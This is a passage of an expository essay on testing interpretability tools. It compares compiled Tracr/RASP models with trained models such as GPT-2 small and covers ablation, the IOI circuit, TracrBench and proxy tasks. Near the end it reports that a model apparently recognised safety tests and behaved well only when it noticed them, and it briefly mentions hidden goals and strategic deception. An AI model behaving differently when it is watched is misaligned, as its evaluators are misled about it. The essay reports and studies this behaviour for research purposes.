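# Testing interpretability tools on compiled models and on real models

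## What interpretability tools claim and how a claim can be checked

An interpretability tool takes a trained neural network and returns a claim about how the network computes its output. People need such tools because nobody writes down the procedure that a trained network follows. Engineers choose an architecture and a body of data, and an optimiser then adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the network's procedure. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare this to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

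Interpretability tools can be wrong, so researchers test them, but they disagree about which networks to use. Some use a network built to follow a chosen mechanism, so they can compare the tool's answer with the correct one. Others use an ordinary trained network, usually a language model, because that is the kind they want to understand, but they have no known correct answer to compare with the tool's.

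### Transformers and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions. At a given token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, gathers information from them in proportion to their weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. The head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs add up. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector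 at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

Since all communication runs through this shared sum, a researcher can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and an edge joins one node to a later node that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that carries out a given task. Even GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model from OpenAI, has 144 heads to choose from (12 in each of its 12 layers), in addition to the MLPs and edges.

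### A claim about 26 heads

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences. The model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

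Wang and colleagues then claimed that 26 attention heads produce most of this behavior, roughly as follows. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record the position of the repeated name. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads pass that information to the name mover heads, which then attend less to John. The name movers attend to Mary instead and copy her name to the output. Wang and colleagues checked the copying separately by calculating what a name mover would write if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

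Circuit analysis involves two claims, one about which components matter and one about what each of them does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that most of the effort to automate it has gone into finding the components. Human researchers still do most of the work of describing what each component does.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) and checking whether the model's prediction changes. This is called ablation, and its three common forms differ in what replaces the activation.

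Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can cause damage unrelated to names.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still carries the information that a name belongs in this spot, but no information about which name.

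Counterfactual ablation, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a chosen contrasting input. One could run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", save the output of one name mover head, and paste it into the run on the original sentence. If the prediction shifts towards "John", the head was carrying information about the answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing tools, bases its evaluations on this kind of ablation. One argument for it is that the component only takes values that it would take on some input. However, the contrasting input partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if this input swaps one name for a random one, the experiment is about preferring the right name to a random name, rather than producing the right name.

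A researcher can also ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's average logit gap. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs in place throughout, though, so the heads were not quite running alone. When they knocked out every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

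A good explanation should also predict something new. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from under 1%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so it is only supporting evidence.

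### Features and superposition

Heads and MLPs are large units, and some tools are designed to find smaller ones called features. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this word is a name". A common working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. If the directions all had to be perpendicular, a vector with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and showed that they can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap a little, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference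 is low when features are rare and seldom occur together. Superposition also means that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. They are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a few active features out of many. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of what happens in such tiny networks also happens in large ones.

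### The missing answer key

Every check described so far compares a claim with the model's behaviour rather than its mechanism, because nobody has a written description of a trained language model's mechanism. This matters because false or partial explanations can also pass behavioural checks.

A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still leave out part of the mechanism, as work on indirect object identification (IOI) shows. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, they were surprised to find that the logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, did so instead. They then built a simpler circuit without these backup heads and without some heads that push against the right answer. It was about as faithful as the full circuit.

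A model could run two identical circuits side by side and give the right answer if either of them works. An explanation that identified only one circuit would still reproduce the behaviour when everything else was ablated, but it would miss half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The simpler circuit failed when they removed random sets of heads. The 26-head circuit passed that version, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the circuit and model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit gap. The published circuit is therefore incomplete, although it is one of the most carefully studied in any language model.

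Labels for individual heads are no more reliable. An earlier study described one head in the IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues examined that head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. I would not call the label simply false on that basis, and neither do they, but it is a poor standard for judging other people's results.

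The field therefore lacks ground truth, the mechanism that a model is known to implement. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) argue in *InterpBench* that trusting a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, which is impossible on models whose true circuits are unknown.

### Compiled, semi-synthetic and real models

One way around the problem is to build a network whose mechanism is already known. A compiled model is a transformer whose weights come directly from a human-written program, without training on data. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that produces such models. A semi-synthetic model is trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, but under constraints that force it to follow a chosen mechanism. Gupta and colleagues made theirs with a method called strict interchange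 intervention training. Both are constructed models, since people built them to have a known mechanism. A real model learned from data in the ordinary way, and nobody specified its mechanism.

| Kind of model | What people know about its mechanism | How closely it resembles the models people care about |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | All of it, down to the meaning of each dimension of the residual stream | Not closely: most weights and activations are zero, and no features are in superposition |
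| Semi-synthetic | Which heads and MLPs carry out which step, though not how each one does so internally | More closely: the weights look like those of an ordinarily trained network, but the models are tiny and each does a single task |
| Real | Only what researchers have inferred from experiments | It is one of those models, or a smaller relative |

The words "smaller relative" are necessary in the last row because commercial systems are much larger than the real models used in these tests. The four real models in the experiments by Mueller and colleagues range from GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion. A result on GPT-2 small also may not hold for a commercial system.

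When a model's circuit is known, a researcher can count how many of the circuit's edges a tool found and how many of the edges the tool reported are wrong. On a real model, the researcher can't make this count and has to use measures such as faithfulness instead.

### Where researchers differ

Much of the argument is about how realistic compiled models are. Lindner and colleagues expect them always to be simpler than real models and easier to interpret, and warn that a tool might do well by exploiting this simplicity. Gupta and colleagues think that training brings constructed models much closer to natural ones, at least for their size. How close they can get is an open question, because the constraints that keep the mechanism known might also keep it unnatural.

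People also disagree about what we can infer about real models from a result on a constructed one. Lindner and colleagues treat success on a constructed model as a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues make the stronger claim that a tool which cannot find accurate circuits in their small models will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. This does not quite follow, because a method might depend on some property that real models have and constructed ones lack, a possibility that Lindner and colleagues raise. Such a method would fail on constructed models but still work on real ones.

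Finally, marking a tool against an answer key assumes that there is one correct answer. Suppose one tool returns a list of 26 heads for IOI and another returns the rule "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other". Both could be right. Haklay and colleagues observe that equally valid explanations may differ in level of abstraction or framing. Compiling a known program into a network does not obviously settle this, because the program is one true description of what the network does, and there may be others.

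## The case for testing on compiled models

Researchers who favour compiled models want to be able to prove a tool wrong. If a tool reports an unexpected connection in a language model, its defenders can always suggest that the model really works that way. They cannot make this argument about a compiled model, because the program it was compiled from determines which connections it uses.

Known answers also help researchers calibrate their trust in a tool. A researcher who has run a tool on fifty compiled models knows roughly how often it misses part of a mechanism and which kinds of mechanism it tends to miss, and can account for this when interpreting its output on a language model. Lindner and colleagues compare current practice to inventing a microscope lens without ever looking through it at a familiar object. Researchers could instead use circuits that people have reverse-engineered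 from real models as the answer key. These circuits are more realistic, as Lindner and colleagues accept, but they take a lot of work to find and may be incomplete or inaccurate even after careful study, as the 26-head circuit for IOI turned out to be.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran this kind of check on the methods that neuroscientists use to study brains. They applied those methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from the era of the Apple I and the early Atari consoles. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors through logic gates and adders to the cycle in which it fetches and executes instructions. An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from the map could run old video games while recording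 the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of the chip and simulated ten seconds of each.

Jonas and Kording began with lesions. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. For another 186, it stopped exactly one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions such as addition and aren't specific to any one game.

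Lesioning is another name for ablation, and forcing an input to a fixed value is close to zero ablation. Each result was correct, because the game did fail without that transistor. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the transistor exists specifically for that game, and people who study circuits in language models can make the same mistake.

The other methods did little better. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against some property. Jonas and Kording plotted how often transistors switched on against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, and a few showed strong tuning. But they knew from the chip's design that the five they displayed had no direct connection with pixel brightness. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's future activity. It correctly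 found that the chip's registers influence its accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the obvious influence in the opposite direction. Finally, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals they knew the chip used. Some of the six correctly matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal, but this told them little about how the chip processes information.

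The study is a strong argument for testing methods on systems with known answers, because its results looked very like the ones these methods produce on brains. Nothing in the output showed that the methods had failed. Jonas and Kording could tell only because they already knew how the chip worked.

The study has weaknesses, and Jonas and Kording point out most of them. They describe their use of the methods as naive. They simulated only the start of each game, and they think lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also warn against generalising from processors to brains. Still, they ask how a method can be expected to work on a brain if it fails on a simple processor, which is deterministic, has one type of transistor and allows any experiment. Their argument is fairly convincing for lesions, because damage to a brain is harder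 to control and other regions may take over the lost function. It is less convincing for tuning curves, which they concede may suit brains better if brain areas are more modular than the chip.

Jonas and Kording judged that the results fell well short of what a student of computer architecture learns, but they did not score the methods. A test of interpretability tools should ideally produce a numerical score, and it needs a transformer with a known mechanism rather than a chip.

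### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced the programming language that made such transformers possible, RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). RASP only allows operations that a transformer can carry out. Every variable is a sequence of the same length as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the input, and `indices`, which holds the positions, counting from 0. A programmer builds everything else with a few kinds of operation.

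Elementwise operations change the value at each position without using values from any other position. On the input "hello", for example, `3 * indices` gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. Elementwise operations correspond to an MLP.

`select` determines which positions attend to which. It takes two sequences and a condition, such as "equal to" or "less than", and checks the condition for every pair of positions. The result is a grid of true and false values with one row for each attending position.

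`aggregate` then takes this grid and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values in each row. If the third position selects the first two positions, which hold 10 and 20, its result is 15. A `select` followed by an `aggregate` corresponds to an attention head.

RASP also has a `selector_width` function, which counts how many positions each row selects. A program can use it to sort a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it, which gives its place in the sorted list. The program then uses a second `select` and an `aggregate` to move the number there.

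Turning such programs into weights is useful because a transformer trained on the same task may learn a different method. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs, and most of them reached an accuracy of at least 99.5%. On some tasks, the trained attention patterns resembled those of the program, but on sorting they did not. The sorting program needs two layers, but transformers with one layer averaged 99.0%, compared with 99.8% for those with two. These models appeared to have learned to count how often each token occurred in the whole input, from which every position could work out its own output. Scoring a tool on such a model against the two-layer program would therefore have tested it against the wrong algorithm.

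So the mechanism has to come directly from the program. Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads a program needs, but left it to others to translate the program into weights.

### How Tracr compiles a program

Tracr, the compiler that Lindner and colleagues built, does this translation. Their main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", counting the current one:

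```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The middle line lets each position select itself and every position before it. The last line averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr turns this program into a transformer in six steps.

1. **It draws the program as a graph.** Each operation becomes a node. Here `tokens` feeds into `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed into `frac_prevs`, which is the output.
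2. **It lists the values that each variable can take.** The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed. With at most three tokens, for instance, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr needs these lists to decide how to store the variables, and they sometimes include values that never occur.
3. **It translates each node separately.** Elementwise operations become small MLPs, which either look up the answer in a table or approximate a numerical function with straight-line segments. Each `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
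4. **It assigns the pieces to layers.** A piece must come after everything it depends on, and attention layers must alternate with MLPs. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the model is correct but sometimes larger than necessary.
5. **It puts the model together.** Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses at any layer. At this stage the model is in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension still has a label.
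6. **It writes the weights.** Tracr merges the pieces that share a layer and converts them into the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

A real attention head always gives every position some weight, whereas `select` only allows true or false. The head turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. Tracr gives selected positions a score of about 100 and the others about 0, so an unselected position gets about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one, which is effectively zero. If *k* positions are selected, each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/*k*, and the head outputs the average of their values.

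A row that selects nothing causes a different problem, since the weights must still add up to 1. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the beginning of every input and can give it a score of about 50. This is lower than the score of any selected position but higher than that of any unselected one, so the head attends to the marker only when the row selects nothing.

### Running frac_prevs on "x a c x"

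The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, which consists of the token, its position and a constant 1 that some layers need. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and start at zero.

Only two of the model's four layers compute anything. Attention 1 is empty because this architecture has to start with an attention layer and the program doesn't need one yet. MLP 1 computes `is_x`, Attention 2 computes `frac_prevs`, and MLP 2 is also empty. On the input "x a c x", the model produces the following values.

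| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from MLP 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens over which Attention 2 averages | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| `frac_prevs`, from Attention 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The last value is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4, or 1/2. The model then reads its output from the `frac_prevs` dimension and ignores the other 13.

Even this tiny model can expose a bad inference. Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to examine classifier probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations to see whether the layer represents some property. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at each layer of this model to find where the model computes whether a token is "x". Every probe would succeed, even before MLP 1 has run, because one of the input dimensions already represents the token "x" and Tracr never erases it. A probe would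 also succeed after Attention 2, when no later layer uses the information. The probes would show that the information is present but not where the model computes or uses it, a limitation that a researcher could easily miss on a language model.

### Precision, recall and edge AUROC

The known circuit also lets us score a tool. To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out Attention 1 and treat the input embedding, MLP 1, Attention 2, MLP 2 and the output as five nodes. An edge can run from any node to any later one, so there are ten possible edges, and the program uses four. MLP 1 reads the tokens from the embedding, Attention 2 reads the positions from the embedding and `is_x` from MLP 1, and the output reads from Attention 2.

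Now suppose that a tool gives each edge a score for how important it seems. The scores here are invented.

| Edge | In the true circuit? | Score | False edges that score lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 2 → output | yes | 0.95 | 6 |
| MLP 1 → Attention 2 | yes | 0.80 | 6 |
| MLP 1 → output | no | 0.65 | |
| embedding → MLP 1 | yes | 0.60 | 5 |
| embedding → output | no | 0.55 | |
| embedding → Attention 2 | yes | 0.35 | 4 |
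| Attention 2 → MLP 2 | no | 0.20 | |
| embedding → MLP 2 | no | 0.10 | |
| MLP 1 → MLP 2 | no | 0.05 | |
| MLP 2 → output | no | 0.02 | |

To get a circuit from these scores, a researcher chooses a cutoff and keeps every edge above it. A cutoff of 0.5 keeps five edges, three of which are correct. Precision, the share of kept edges that are correct, is 3/5, or 0.6. Recall, the share of the true circuit's edges that were kept, is 3/4, or 0.75.

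Precision and recall both depend on the cutoff. At 0.7 the tool keeps only two edges and both are correct, so precision rises to 1 but recall falls to 0.5. At 0.3 it keeps six edges, including the whole circuit, so recall is 1 and precision is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two researchers using different cutoffs could therefore report quite different results for the same tool.

Edge AUROC does not require choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Four true edges and six false ones make 24 pairs. The last column of the table counts the pairs in which the true edge scores higher, and 6 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 21, so the edge AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would give about 0.5 on average, and a tool that scored every true edge above every false one would get 1.

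A high edge AUROC can be misleading when the circuit is a small part of a large graph. If a model has 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a tool with an edge AUROC of 0.95 will rank about 50 false edges above each true edge, on average. A cutoff low enough to include a typical true edge will therefore include mostly false ones, so precision and recall are worth reporting as well.

The answer key also shows what kind of mistake a tool makes. In this example, the two false edges with high scores both run straight to the output from nodes that carry information about which tokens are "x". That information is related to the right answer, but the model doesn't compute its output directly from those nodes. It would be easy to make much the same mistake about the transistors that seemed tuned to pixel brightness. With many compiled models, a researcher could check whether a tool makes this mistake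 regularly and try to fix it.

### Where the test programs come from

A tool might do well on one compiled model by luck, so researchers need many programs to compile. But RASP is awkward to write because it has no general loops, and familiar algorithms often need a complete redesign.

In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to get language models to write RASP programs for 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 according to whether its position is even or odd. A version of GPT-4 wrote correct programs for 49 of the tasks, and they wrote the rest by hand. They used 20 of the programs as examples in the prompt and tested several language models on the other 101 tasks. GPT-4-turbo did best, solving 57 with five attempts at each task. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python, so the difficulty was mainly with RASP, which Thurnherr and Scheurer suspect was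 rare in its training data. They expected later models to do better than these 2024 ones, so the result is probably a poor guide to what is possible now.

Checking the programs and compiled models matters more than the success rate, because an error in the answer key would make a good tool look bad. Thurnherr and Scheurer ran each program on 1,000 inputs and compared its output with that of an ordinary Python function for the same task. They then compiled the program into a transformer and tested it on the same inputs. These checks would catch most incorrect programs and most compilation errors.

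The collection is still fairly easy. Most of its programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43. The largest compiled model has 2.7 million parameters. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing tools but not for developing them, because it is small and compiled weights look very different from trained ones. It has remained in use, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists it as a source of RASP programs, alongside a second collection of 86.

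Generating programs at random takes much less work. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) used Tracr to produce a large set of programs and their weights to train a network that translates weights back into RASP. Thurnherr and Scheurer object that random programs are often hard to understand and don't correspond to realistic algorithms. This probably matters less for training a decompiler than for a benchmark, where someone may want to know why a tool failed.

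### Newer compilers

Other researchers have tried to widen the range of programs that can be compiled into weights. ALTA, a language and compiler by Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), adds loops. It compiles to transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, so a program can run one step per layer until it has finished. One ALTA program checks whether a row of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. It moves along the row one position per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1.

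ALTA also takes much less space than Tracr when a function has several inputs. Tracr builds a table with an entry for every combination of input values, so checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words would take 26⁵ entries, or almost 12 million. ALTA stores only the rules the function needs, here one per word. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to compile a program for SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLPs need fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The program solves every example, although the longest ones take up to 512 layers.

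This could give tests of interpretability tools longer and more varied mechanisms, but so far that is mostly a possibility. Shaw and colleagues built ALTA to study what transformers can express and learn, and mention such tests only as a possible use. Their experiments also suggest that a better compiler may add mechanisms that training rarely produces. They trained transformers in the ordinary way on the odd-or-even task, using rows of up to 20 digits, and tested them on longer rows. The models failed when a row contained more ones than they had seen in training. The step-by-step program would not fail like that, but a program that counts the ones and looks up the total would, if its table stopped at the largest count in the training data.

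More recent work puts known programs into pretrained language models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a language model to implement three RASP algorithms, and could then read the program's variables from one part of its residual stream. Because the program is trained into the model, the known mechanism is no longer guaranteed by construction.

In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) writes arithmetic circuits directly into the weights of models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, without any training. The main obstacle is that these models rescale the residual vector before each layer by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so a circuit that stores the number 5 may read back a very different number. To correct for this, Sah stores a fixed reference value next to each number. Rescaling multiplies both by the same unknown factor, which cancels when the circuit divides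 one by the other. The method also adds extra dimensions for the circuits and leaves the original ones to the language model. In Sah's tests on six-digit arithmetic, the two main models scored 99.17% and 100%.

These results are self-reported in a preprint by a single researcher, whose aim was reliable arithmetic. If they hold up, they suggest a harder test than a small standalone model, because a tool would have to find a known circuit among billions of unrelated weights. But the extra dimensions might make the circuit too easy to spot, and the answer key would cover only that circuit.

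Compilers have become more common in theoretical work too. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) comes with code that compiles Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, into transformers to check that a mathematical construction works. But *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, still lists program scale and the variety of operations among the approach's significant limitations.

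### What compiled models leave out

Lindner and colleagues are open about how far their models are from real ones, and several of the differences could affect a test.

An attention head in a Tracr model gives equal weight to every position it selects and no weight to the rest, whereas heads in real models can spread their attention unevenly. Tracr heads also can't implement some simple conditions, such as selecting positions that meet condition A or condition B. Adding the scores for A and B gives 2 to positions that meet both and 1 to positions that meet only one. Tracr then multiplies these scores by 100, so almost all the attention goes to the positions that meet both. The programmer has to rewrite the program to avoid such combinations.

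RASP programs also return one definite output, while a language model returns a probability for every possible next token. Circuits in real models, including the one for IOI, often work by making some tokens a little more likely and others less so. RASP can't express this kind of mechanism, so a tool's score on Tracr models doesn't measure how well it would handle one.

Tracr and ALTA both leave out layer normalisation, the rescaling that made Sah's task difficult, although most language models have it. If a tool handles rescaling badly, tests on compiled models without it would not reveal the problem.

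The test is also too easy because each dimension of a Tracr model's residual stream has a single meaning, unlike in a real model. A person can often work out the mechanism just by printing the activations, and a tool that examines one dimension at a time has an unfair advantage. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would remove this advantage by spreading each variable over many dimensions without changing the computation. Compressing the stream into fewer dimensions would hide the variables more thoroughly, but it can also change the mechanism.

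Size is the hardest limit to overcome. The largest model in TracrBench has about a fortieth of the parameters of GPT-2 small, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a complete language model. Writing the program is a bigger obstacle than compiling it. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP, because nobody knows how to write one in any programming language. Compiled models can therefore only contain mechanisms that people have already thought of, but much of the reason for studying real models is to discover new mechanisms.

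## The case for testing on real models

Researchers who prefer to test on real models argue that the tools are meant to explain trained language models. Compiled models don't need explaining, because the programs they were compiled from are already known. A good result on a compiled model only shows that a tool can recover a mechanism that is small, tidy and the only one in its network. The mechanisms in trained models are more complicated, possibly in ways that nobody has thought to build into a test.

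### What training adds

Superposition is the most obvious difference. Each variable in a Tracr model has its own dimensions, so a tool never has to distinguish a weak feature from interference by other features, which it has to do constantly on a language model.

Trained models also use the same components for many tasks, whereas a compiled model runs one program. The IOI circuit contains induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Normally this helps a model continue a repeated phrase, but Wang and colleagues found that in IOI these heads instead send the S-inhibition heads information about where the repeated name first appeared. A tool that labelled the heads by their usual behaviour would get their role in this task wrong.

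Backup components may be the hardest problem. Many tools estimate a component's importance by ablating it and measuring how much the output changes. But in IOI, backup heads make up for lost name movers, so such a tool could score the name movers' importance as close to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. A Tracr model isn't trained, so it has backup heads only if a programmer writes them in.

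A tool could therefore get a perfect edge AUROC on every model in TracrBench without being tested on any of these difficulties. Even Lindner and colleagues regard this only as a minimum requirement, so the disagreement is about how valuable it is to meet that requirement.

### Judging tools by measurable tasks

One response is to judge tools by what they help people do instead of scoring their explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 post from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explains why the team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are problems on today's models that stand in for problems it expects with future ones.

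One reason for the change was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. One of its main measures was how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell how much this mattered. It learned more by trying to use the autoencoders on actual tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

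Their main example of a good proxy task comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

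This kind of test needs no answer key, and it uses the models people are worried about. But it mostly shows that a tool is useful, not that it describes the mechanism correctly. The Google DeepMind team accepts that the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals. It also mentions that the direction might have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this, but deciding between the two explanations again requires investigating the mechanism.

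Some proxy tasks test understanding more directly. If a researcher claims that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should stop the refusals, which anyone can check. Researchers have also trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. That test has a known answer for one fact about the model, but not for its mechanism. Any such task can mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only catches a model openly planning to lie. It could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

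The team's argument doesn't support every test on a real model. The team groups GPT-2 small with toy models because both are so far from current systems that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. If that is right, it counts against IOI in GPT-2 small, the most popular real-model test.

Researchers don't know the correct mechanism in a real model in advance, so they mostly check a tool's claims about mechanisms by comparing its answer with a circuit that people found by hand, or by measuring the faithfulness of the circuit it returns.

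### Hand-found circuits as an answer key

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the output, using a technique they call path patching. Unlike ordinary ablation, which changes what a head sends to every later component, path patching changes only what it sends to a chosen target, so other heads cannot compensate along the way. They took the replacement values from the same kind of three-name sentences they used for mean ablation.

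1. They began with the output logits as the target and tested every head. Patching three heads in the later layers sharply reduced the gap between the two names. These were the name movers. Patching two other heads increased the gap, which meant that they normally push against the right answer.
2. They then asked what determines where the name movers attend. Their target was the name movers' queries, the vectors that a head uses to choose which positions to attend to. Four heads had a large effect, and these became the S-inhibition heads.
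3. Next they traced the information that the S-inhibition heads pass on. It came mainly from four heads at the second mention of the repeated name. Two attended to the first mention, and the other two were induction heads, which attended to the token just after it.
4. The induction heads depended in turn on heads that copy information from each token to the next one.
5. Finally, they knocked out the name movers and repeated the first step. They chose the eight heads that now had the strongest direct effect and called them backups.

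At each stage they also looked at attention patterns and ran extra experiments to work out what the heads were doing.

This work is careful, but it doesn't give a complete account of the circuit. The search follows the largest effects, so it can miss heads that each contribute a little. Choosing eight backup heads was a judgement, and a different cutoff would have changed the circuit's size. The search covered attention heads but not MLPs. Wang and colleagues also say they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they left out some checks on other heads for lack of time.

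Hand-found circuits are better for detecting a tool's omissions than its false positives. If a tool reports a head or an MLP that is not in the published circuit, the tool may be wrong or the researchers may have missed something, and we can't tell which from the comparison. But a tool that finds none of the name movers has probably gone wrong, because the evidence for those heads is strong.

Tools built on language models bring another problem, since the answer may have been in the model's training data. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that runs experiments on a circuit's components and describes what each one does. Its descriptions seemed to match those in six published analyses fairly well. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses, and it could guess others from superficial clues. Researchers can avoid this by writing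 a new program and compiling it into a model.

### The faithfulness formula

Faithfulness doesn't need a published circuit at all. The 87% for the IOI circuit was a simple ratio of two logit gaps. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use a formula with a baseline:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. The measure m is a logit gap, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the counterfactual input.

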